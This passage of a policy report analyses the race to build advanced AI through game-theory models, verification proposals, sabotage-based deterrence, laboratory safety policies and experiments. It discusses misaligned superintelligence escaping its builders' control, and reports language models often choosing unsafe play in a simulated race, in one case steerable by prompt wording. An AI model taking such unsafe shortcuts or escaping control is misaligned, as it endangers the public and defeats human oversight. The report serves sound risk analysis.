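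Amodei argues that even if no country could dominate the others, the world might divide into blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each autocracy using its own AI to make its rule at home permanent. This is a serious worry, but it is a much better reason to withhold chips from autocracies than to develop AI faster. An American lead would not help people living under a government that already had enough AI to repress them.

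### A race across thin ice

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, calls the race to build AGI a suicide race rather than an arms race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He thinks we are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so if anyone builds it, both sides lose.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, made a similar point in 2023 by describing a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. One person runs because he thinks his neighbour might start running at any moment and that he can run more carefully. The ice can still break under both of them, even if he is right about his neighbour and is the better runner.

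Both analogies assume that the danger is high. Amodei considers misalignment a real risk but denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is even probable. A government that agreed with him would think the ice fairly thick. A government that feared the ice might still run if it was sure its neighbour would run anyway and thought it would be almost as bad as drowning if the neighbour reached the riches first. Grace's example therefore shows that being the more careful runner isn't reason enough to run, but it doesn't show that running is always a mistake.

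Tegmark thinks rival countries can be persuaded not to race, even without a treaty. He proposes that each country allow AI tools it can control and ban systems whose makers cannot show, with numbers, that they are safe, as regulators already do for aircraft and nuclear reactors. He expects the United States and China to adopt such rules separately and coordinate later, because no government wants a machine to take power from it. This depends on their leaders sharing his estimate of the danger. A leader who thought that AI was probably controllable, and that the other side was secretly building it, would see the ban as a handicap.

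### Why winning may defeat the purpose

Katzke and Futerman try to avoid the dispute about how dangerous AI is. They accept the racers' assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They also assume, as racers must, that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Then they work out how such governments would behave.

If China's leaders believed that an American project was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they would have reason to attack it before it finished. They might use a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping to avoid all-out war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly resorted to force.

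The United States could escape this danger in three ways, and each one undermines the case for racing. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing. The United States might try to hide the project, but it could hardly conceal data centres of the necessary size. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, but then they would be close behind, and the lead that Aschenbrenner and Amodei want to use for safety work would not exist. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because China keeps up if its spies can steal the work and has more reason to attack if they can't.

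A country that won the race without a war would own a system capable of defeating a superpower, and that system could presumably defeat its owner too. To give a decisive advantage, the system would also have to improve too fast for rivals to respond, which would leave its builders little time to work out how to control it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall. They argue only that it becomes more likely and worse if racers are right that AI would give a decisive advantage.

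And if the builders did keep control, a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as the United States had over China, which would make a coup much easier. The racers aimed to protect liberal democracy, but they would have made it depend on the goodwill of a few people who had worked fast and in secret.

This argument is most damaging to the boldest version of the case for racing. Someone making a more modest case can say that superintelligence would bring a large advantage rather than total dominance. War and coups would then be less likely, but coming second would also be less terrible, so the motive for racing would shrink along with the dangers. They may not shrink equally, though, because a rival decides whether to attack based on its beliefs about the technology, which may be wrong. If leaders everywhere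 wrongly believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, they could end up in a war over an advantage that no one would gain. Katzke and Futerman note that talk of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991" gives China and Russia clear reason to worry.

A better reply from racers is that American restraint would not remove these dangers if China went ahead. The right policy for the United States then depends on what it expects China to do and how it could change that.

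### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Advocates of racing usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs of this kind and revise them in three steps. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of the two states.

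| Outcome | Racers' view | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting a decisive lead | After counting the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision accounts for several independent ways a race could end in catastrophe. Misaligned AI could take over, but even perfectly obedient AI could serve a dictator, provoke a preventive war or disrupt society faster than institutions can adapt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pay particular attention to nuclear war. If AI could find hidden missiles and submarines, each side would be tempted to strike first, and faster military decisions would leave less time to correct a false alarm. Solving alignment would not remove the risks from obedient AI, and a race would leave too little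 time for many of the remedies, such as laws and treaties.

Their second change reduces the reward for racing alone, because of the doubts about a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true in the strict sense, since a state whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or not. But if the rival races, the state still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

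The argument therefore depends mostly on the last change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of joint restraint to 5 because cooperation, perhaps helped by deterrence, would reduce the risks and need not increase the danger of war. A state now prefers to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races, which makes the game a trust dilemma. A sceptic can object that they have replaced "both hold back" with "both cooperate successfully", when the sceptic doubts that cooperation would succeed.

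Katzke and Futerman reach the same kind of game with different numbers. Joint restraint gives each side 10, a lone racer gets 2, the state it leaves behind gets 0, and if both race each gets 1. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better if p is greater than 1/9, about 11 per cent. The same calculation gives a threshold of 1/3 with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers, while in the prisoner's dilemma they started with, racing is better whatever the value of p.

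Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs means much, so the two thresholds illustrate a trend and are not estimates. The worse a mutual race is compared with joint restraint, the less confidence a state needs in its rival before restraint makes sense.

Leaders also have to know whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. If they think AI is easy to control, they will see a prisoner's dilemma either way. The specialists in Karnofsky's survey disagreed too widely to settle the question. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They argue that no state is in that position, because each side's decision to race affects the other's.

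Katzke and Futerman describe a state that would still choose to build superintelligence. In their example, the United States thinks it would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it built it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, ending in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If American leaders regard those outcomes as equally bad, they will build, because building carries the lower risk. But if they thought Chinese dominance was half as bad as loss of control, and expected China to keep control of its system, the expected harm would be the same either way and this reason for building would disappear.

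### Checking up on a rival

A government in a trust dilemma needs good reason to believe that its rival is holding back. Aschenbrenner thought no treaty could provide one. He argued that Cold War arms control agreements were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would not have changed much. He compared an agreement not to build superintelligence to an agreement to give up all nuclear weapons, under which a country that cheated even slightly could come to dominate the others. Amodei wrote in January that there was no meaningful way to enforce restraint.

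Katzke and Futerman answer with research on why arms control is rare. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that the main obstacle is inspection. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but if they see too much, they learn things that would help their own country in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe then found that inspection is easiest when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one, and when the technology isn't already in use throughout the economy and the armed forces.

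AI in general fails both tests, so Katzke and Futerman propose a treaty that would restrict only attempts to build superintelligence. Such a project would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. No hospital or army depends on superintelligence, because it does not exist yet. Governments could keep these data centres separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors learned less about the military systems. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could help catch some violations that satellites missed. The checks would not have to be perfect, because in a trust dilemma neither side wants to cheat unless it expects the other to.

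Some parts of this proposal have held up better than others. Very large data centres are still hard to hide, but a project to build superintelligence may be hard to tell from an ordinary business, because a company could get there by releasing one profitable model after another. If AI is now doing much of the work of improving AI, some of the most dangerous progress may be taking place in research that satellites cannot detect. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make verification harder.

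They also expected little need for enforcement, because the prospect of war would be deterrent enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who share their conclusion, think enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to punish quite small violations. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but admit that there are few concrete proposals. Their view of enforcement seems closer to the truth, because a small violation could matter a great deal if AI were improving quickly, and the other side might not find out in time.

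By September 2026 Amodei had partly changed his mind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls for slowing the rate at which AI models improve, in three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Next, democracies would agree on common standards and limits. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Evaluators could see research that doesn't show up in satellite images, but China and the United States would each have to let outsiders into their most sensitive laboratories, which brings back the problem Coe and Vaynman identified.

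Amodei also gave up a common argument against delay, that safety research needs more powerful models to study. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now considers current models extremely useful for that research and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Models powerful enough for safety research may therefore already exist.

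The reaction showed how hard the last step would be. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) notes that the essay proposing the slowdown also urged Washington to deny China powerful chips and crack down on smuggling. On the American side, Leavy (2026) criticized the plan in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei can answer that Cold War rivals bargained while also trying to stay ahead. But in a trust dilemma, each side has to believe that the other prefers joint restraint to winning, and a rival asked to slow down while losing access to chips has reason to doubt that.

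### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to prevent a race even if states don't trust each other much. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Since every major power could do this to the others, none would gain by trying to build superintelligence.

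The idea is based on the same fears that drive the race. If governments believe that a rival's superintelligence could end their independence, they are unlikely to do nothing while it is built. Sabotage also takes far fewer resources than winning a race, and a state can threaten it without first reaching an agreement with anyone.

However, the threat has to be believable, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it may become less so. A government would guard such a project closely and could use large numbers of AI agents to repair its software. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left. A state might then risk nuclear war by firing on a data centre where it wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence.

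Everyone also has to understand the threat the same way. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but governments could easily disagree about when an ordinary AI project had become an attempt at superintelligence. A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence might not realise that its new data centre was a provocation. David Abecassis argued that the scheme would need changes before it met the conditions for deterrence, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney concluded that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work.

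Even successful deterrence would be temporary, because algorithms and chips would keep improving and eventually a small data centre could do what once took a giant one. States might also train their AI systems to outwit and overpower rivals, which seems unwise when they hope to control those systems themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some value in the extra time deterrence could provide, especially if governments used it to negotiate, but they don't know whether deterrence would reduce the risk of war or misalignment overall. A race would also raise both risks, so these objections to deterrence do not show that racing is safer.

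### How much danger a race can justify

Both racers and their critics tend to argue about the size of the danger, but how much danger is acceptable also depends on how bad it would be for the rival to win. The simple calculation that follows illustrates this. It is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

Give the good actor's success a value of 1 and a disaster, such as losing control of AI, a value of 0. Give the rival's success a value of v. If the good actor doesn't race, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and that if no disaster happens each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning. The expected value of not racing is

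0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v).

Racing raises the good actor's chance of winning to 70 per cent, again assuming no disaster, and changes the chance of disaster to d. The expected value of racing is

(1 − d) × (0.7 + 0.3v).

Racing pays if the second value is larger than the first, which means that

d < 1 − 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v) / (0.7 + 0.3v).

If the rival's success is as bad as disaster, v is 0. Not racing is then worth 0.45 and racing is worth 0.7 × (1 − d), so racing is better only if d is below 1 − 0.45/0.7, or about 36 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for two milder views of the rival.

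| Value of the rival's success (v) | Value of not racing | Value of racing if disaster never happened | Racing pays if the chance of disaster stays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.85 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.97 | 12% |

Two advisers could agree on every technical question and still give opposite advice about racing. If both expected racing to raise the chance of disaster from 10 to 25 per cent, an adviser who thought the rival's victory would be as bad as disaster would recommend racing, while one who thought it would be half as good as the good actor's own victory would not. Someone who saw little difference between the two sides would reject almost any added danger. The argument for racing therefore depends largely on how bad people think the rival's victory would be, even when those making the argument seem to be talking about technology.

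Amodei fears a permanent global dictatorship, so he has reason to put v close to 0. Someone who expected Chinese leaders to use AI harshly at home but to leave most other countries alone would choose a higher number. For the deliberately cruel rulers in Karnofsky's footnote, v could even be negative, and if it were −0.5, racing would be worthwhile up to a 59 per cent chance of disaster. Because the answer depends so much on v, estimates of it deserve at least as much scrutiny as forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

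The chance of disaster isn't fixed either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and so rejects the comparison to rolling dice with set odds. A racer can lower d by taking more precautions, if racing leaves time for them.

The calculation also favours racing by assuming that it raises the good actor's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If the rival speeds up in response, most of that gain may disappear. If the good actor's chance rises only from 50 to 55 per cent, the limits fall to about 18 per cent when v is 0, 13 per cent when it is 0.5 and between 10 and 11 per cent when it is 0.9.

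## How a race changes careful developers

The case for racing depends on good actors staying careful while they race. Precautions take time, so a developer that expects a rival to finish first has a reason to skip some of them, even if it fears a disaster as much as anyone. Researchers have tried to estimate how strong that reason is, first with mathematical models and more recently by putting people and AI systems into simulated races. Several AI companies now describe in their safety policies what they will do if their rivals take less care.

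### Why enmity makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus s wins, and its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Skipping precautions gains a team little when µ is large, because capability mostly decides the race, but can easily win the race when µ is small.

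Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. This value, 1 − e, is the same as v in the earlier calculation of how much danger a race can justify.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This could happen because a laboratory can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard AI will be to build. All the teams then face the same choice and settle on the same safety level, s, so each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Now suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

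- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the team gains ε × se/µ.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs the team ε/n.

If the gain is larger than the cost, every team cuts its safety. If it is smaller, every team adds some. They stop when the two are equal, which happens when

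s = µ/(en).

If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams take full precautions. With µ = 1 and two teams, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent when e is 1 and zero when e is 0.5. With five teams, it is 80 per cent when e is 1 and 60 per cent when e is 0.5.

The teams in this model are identical, and they all know the danger and want to avoid it. They cut their precautions because they believe another team's success would be bad, and the worse they think it would be, the more they cut. A low opinion of the rival therefore raises both the danger that a government would accept in order to win and the danger that the race creates.

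The model can also show why a careful team would join such a race. A team with no competitors takes full precautions, since it will finish first anyway. If a second team enters, with µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50 per cent. But the entrant places no value on the first team's success, so staying out is worth 0 to it, while entering gives it a 25 per cent chance of success. By its own standards it is right to enter, and the first team would have done the same in its place.

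Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. Teams could also merge, which would reduce both enmity and the number of teams. Funders could raise µ by favouring kinds of research in which cutting corners brings little advantage.

### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams behave less sensibly when they know their position in the race, though one would expect the opposite. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ = 1.

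| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A team that doesn't know how capable it is has to choose a level of safety that makes sense on average. Once it learns that it is weak, it knows it can only win by taking more risks with safety. If every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, because a leader who can see a rival just behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead.

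I don't think this finding counts against letting inspectors or outside evaluators into rival laboratories, because it concerns knowledge of capability. The teams in the model can already work out how carefully their rivals will behave. Real governments can't, and inspectors are supposed to give them that information. The finding is more a reason to worry about companies that publicise how close they are to the leader. Armstrong and colleagues also note that keeping capabilities secret can make it harder to build trust, so secrecy might lower one risk while raising enmity.

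### A careful team against a reckless one

All the teams in the model have the same fears, but the usual argument for racing is about a rival who doesn't care. The extension below, which is original to this report, gives one team a rival that takes no precautions. As before, µ is 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability.

If the reckless team wins, disaster is certain. The careful team wins only if its capability exceeds the rival's by more than s, which has a probability of (1 − s)²/2. Its AI then works with probability s, so the chance of a good outcome is

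s(1 − s)²/2.

At full safety the careful team never wins, so the chance of a good outcome is zero. At s = 2/3 it wins one race in 18, and the chance is about 4 per cent. Its best choice is s = 1/3, where it wins two races in nine and the chance is 2/27, or about 7 per cent.

So the careful team gives up two-thirds of its precautions for conscientious reasons. Anyone who wanted only to avoid a disaster would make the same cut. Enmity plays no part in the decision, because the rival never succeeds.

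A 7 per cent chance of a good outcome is better than none, but changing the rival could achieve much more. Suppose the rival could be brought to a fixed level of safety r, no higher than 2/3, and the careful team still cared only about avoiding disaster. The team's best choice would then be r + 1/3, and the chance of a good outcome would be r plus the same 7 percentage points. Persuading a reckless rival to take even a tenth of the possible precautions would therefore add 10 percentage points, more than the careful team gains by racing. A laboratory that found an easy way to make AI safer would have a strong reason to give it to the competitor it trusts least.

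Nobody has measured µ or anyone's enmity, so these percentages are not forecasts. The models also treat every precaution as a loss of speed, although an AI that reliably does what its users want is a better product, and an embarrassing accident can slow a company down. In the models, each team makes one choice, has no customers, regulators or employees who might object to it, and can cause a disaster only if it wins. The models also assume that everyone agrees about the danger, but real developers disagree about it enormously. A team that thought the danger was imaginary would drop its precautions without believing it was doing anything wrong.

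The effect of enmity holds under most of these changes, because it requires only some trade-off between speed and safety. The effect of adding teams is less dependable. When each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, adding teams can make the race safer, because the weak teams that gamble are then less likely to win.

### Two countries choosing their speed

Governments can also decide whether to race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the American think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled that decision for two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first country to develop AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country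 still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, which represents dangers such as misalignment, new weapons and war.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is less than c, they are in a trust dilemma, which the RAND researchers call a coordination game.

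The invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25 illustrate the difference. With these values, accelerating alone is worth 2 before counting the cost. The table shows what one country can expect.

| Outcome | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It alone keeps to the baseline | 3 | 1 |

When c is 3, neither country wants to accelerate first. But a country whose rival has already accelerated still gains 2 by following, whatever the value of c. The rival's acceleration has already imposed the full cost on both countries, so following adds nothing to it.

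Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a much bleaker argument on this feature, for a race that is already under way and whose loser gets almost nothing. A catastrophe that would hit everyone is in both players' payoffs, so it cancels out when they decide whether to wait, and making it worse does not deter them. Tan expects that even serious accidents would not slow such a race, and proposes making developers liable for unsafe releases and sharing the winner's prize.

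Tan's argument depends on the second racer adding no danger of its own, which seems unlikely. Two hurried projects create more chances for something to go wrong than one, and by Armstrong's reasoning the leader will cut more corners with someone behind it. In the table, a country would stop following its rival if its own acceleration added more than 2 to its expected loss. Abraham and colleagues list this added danger among the changes that could alter their results. Tan's argument is still a good reason to doubt that fear alone will end a race, particularly if each government thinks the other has already made disaster as likely as it will get.

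Governments can also change their minds. In a second version of the RAND model, the countries choose again in every round. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does both countries earn something from ordinary progress in AI. They can then keep a bargain by threatening each other with what game theorists call a grim trigger. Each keeps to the baseline as long as the other does, but if either accelerates even once, both accelerate for good.

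In the prisoner's dilemma from the table, with c = 1, suppose each country gets 1 per round while both are careful, 0.8 while both accelerate, and 1.5 in a round when it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, keeping the bargain is worth 15 and breaking it is worth about 13. If the chance is 50 per cent, keeping it is worth 7 and breaking it is worth slightly more. A bargain that holds while AGI looks distant can therefore fail when AGI looks close, even if neither country has become more hostile. The threat also works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated, so verification matters here too.

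The least realistic assumption in both versions is that the two governments see the same risks. One sceptical government is enough to start the race. If one believed that c was 3 and the other believed it was 1, the second would accelerate whatever the first did, and the first, knowing this, would accelerate too.

### People in a simulated race

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) assumed that developers copy whatever has worked for others, rather than calculating perfectly like the players in game theory. In their model, unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the prize for finishing is huge, the outcome depends on the chance of a setback. Below about 33 per cent, everyone does better by rushing. Above about 78 per cent, developers learn to be safe without outside pressure. Between those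 figures, they would all be better off working safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway, so regulation helps. In a long race, where everyday income matters more than the final prize, safe developers do much better.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a similar game. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more at once. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, or the two split it if they were level.

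A winner who had chosen Unsafe could then lose everything. The chance of this was a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. In a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe could each expect 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 61 units under the 10 per cent cap, 27 under the 60 per cent cap and 7 under the 90 per cent cap.

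The researchers had registered their two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about as often under the 90 per cent cap as under the 60 per cent cap. Their attitude to risk, measured beforehand by having them choose between gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

A test of caution outside the race did little to predict who would be careful inside it. This matters for anyone who hopes to pick out careful actors in advance. But a choice between gambles is a limited measure of character, and a company's safety record might predict more.

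Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent did. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. People who began with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it.

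The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind chose Unsafe more often, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first moves, and then only barely. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further behind chose Unsafe slightly less often. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so someone should test them again before basing policy on them. In the experiment, each player's risk also affected only that player, and a player who lost the race escaped it entirely. A large real disaster would harm other people too, and losing the race would not protect a developer from it. Real developers might behave better than the players as a result, or worse, since most of the damage would fall on others.

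### Language models in the same race

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models into the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 per cent for Google's three Gemini models.

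The models also responded to different things. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the distance between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the size of the risk. Adding competitors did not steadily increase unsafe play in games with three to five players, although it does in the simplest version of Armstrong's model. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but the researchers could reverse this by telling it that the executive it was playing liked to gamble.

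These numbers don't support a ranking of the companies, or even of how safe the models are. Before interpreting any behaviour, Pham and colleagues tested whether another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave it the arithmetic for each move, its rate of Unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 per cent. A model can therefore produce a plausible series of moves without being able to follow the race. If a company let such a model help decide when to release a product, the company's caution could depend on which model it had bought and how someone had worded the instructions.

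### What laboratories promise if rivals are careless

Two AI laboratories have put their response to careless rivals in writing. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described protecting models from theft as a "collective-action problem", since one company's protections are worth much less to society if others don't match them. In April, OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce any adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. In a later document on its legal obligations,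 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

Anthropic's promises had been stricter. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company said that if it could not protect a model from theft as well as the model required, it would stop training models of equal or greater capability until the protection was in place. This promise did not depend on what rivals did, but Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping to similar ones. The commitment to pause dated from the first version of the policy in 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

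In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier policy. One executive told Semafor that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit Anthropic to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

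An appendix sets out two cases in which Anthropic does promise to delay. If it is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all competitors that have such models, or soon will, can make a strong case that they are safe, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

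Neither promise covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless, which is the situation people have in mind when they argue that good actors must compete. Anthropic, the company best known for its caution, says it would "strongly consider" a pause in circumstances the promises don't cover, but it has not committed to one.

That fits the models fairly well, but rivals were not the only reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to build some of the protections it had planned. It cited a RAND finding that the highest level of security against theft was "currently not possible". A sceptic could add that a pause would have cost the company a lot of money. Some parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic now has to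 publish regular reports on the risks of its models and, for the most capable ones, let outsiders review them. In May 2025 it had also met its earlier standard for protection against chemical and biological misuse, at what it called a reasonable cost, so it took at least one expensive precaution despite the race.

Conditional promises can also be useful. The grim trigger keeps two countries careful because each will stop being careful if the other does. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors works similarly, since it gives them some assurance that they won't fall behind by being careful. OpenAI's clause is harder to defend this way. A threat deters a rival only if carrying it out would hurt the rival, but when OpenAI relaxes one of its own safeguards, it mostly hurts the public, not the company that released an unsafe model.

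Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a subtler version of the same problem. When Google judges whether a model that could help people cause serious harm is safe enough to release, it may consider what other public models can do. If they are just as capable and have few safeguards, the marginal risk of its own release, meaning the harm it adds to what was already possible, is probably low. This is sensible for a single release, but if every careful developer reasons this way, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them, and the next developer then compares its model with a larger group of weakly protected ones. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would limit how far it could lower its safeguards at one time, but it could lower them again after the next careless release. Armstrong and colleagues describe much the same process, in which each team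 trims its precautions slightly in response to the others until they have very few left.

### When a lead buys time

People who favour racing can accept most of this and reply that it shows why the good side needs a comfortable lead. The model supports them up to a point. Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. If the leader works at safety s, the follower can overtake it only by working at a safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower gives up if the second is at least as large, which means that the leader can afford a safety level of

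s = Δ/e.

A leader with a bigger lead can take more precautions. With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a fifth of the possible precautions, and a lead of 0.5 allows half.

But the lead in capability has to exist before anyone starts cutting corners. A laboratory that gets ahead by dropping precautions has already given up the safety it was trying to protect. Pham and colleagues found that in the experiment with human players, winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The rules of the game made that likely, since choosing Unsafe was the only way to move faster. Real laboratories can also get ahead through better researchers or more chips, and those leads would leave more room for caution.

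The enmity in the formula is also the follower's, meaning how much it fears the leader's victory, because the follower decides whether to gamble. Halving that fear improves safety as much as doubling the lead. This supports one part of Amodei's strategy, the offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise compete, but counts against advertising a plan for lasting military superiority. Withholding chips widens the lead but also gives the follower another reason to fear losing, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

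A leader also has to know that it is ahead. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only when the company has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and laboratories don't show each other their unreleased work. A company that underestimated its lead would hurry needlessly, while one that overestimated it might pause and find that a less careful rival had caught up. Outside evaluators who could compare several laboratories' internal models might tell the leader how much time it had, though they would have to keep that information from the laboratories that were behind.

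## The argument for keeping dangerous capabilities from bad actors

A careful laboratory that gets ahead still has to decide who may use what it has built. The case for restricting access starts from the premise that the worst user can matter more than all other users combined, even if such people are rare.

### One in a million

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hardly anyone would want to destroy a city, but people vary so much that a few will do almost anything, whether from hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer badly for it. He thinks it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people.

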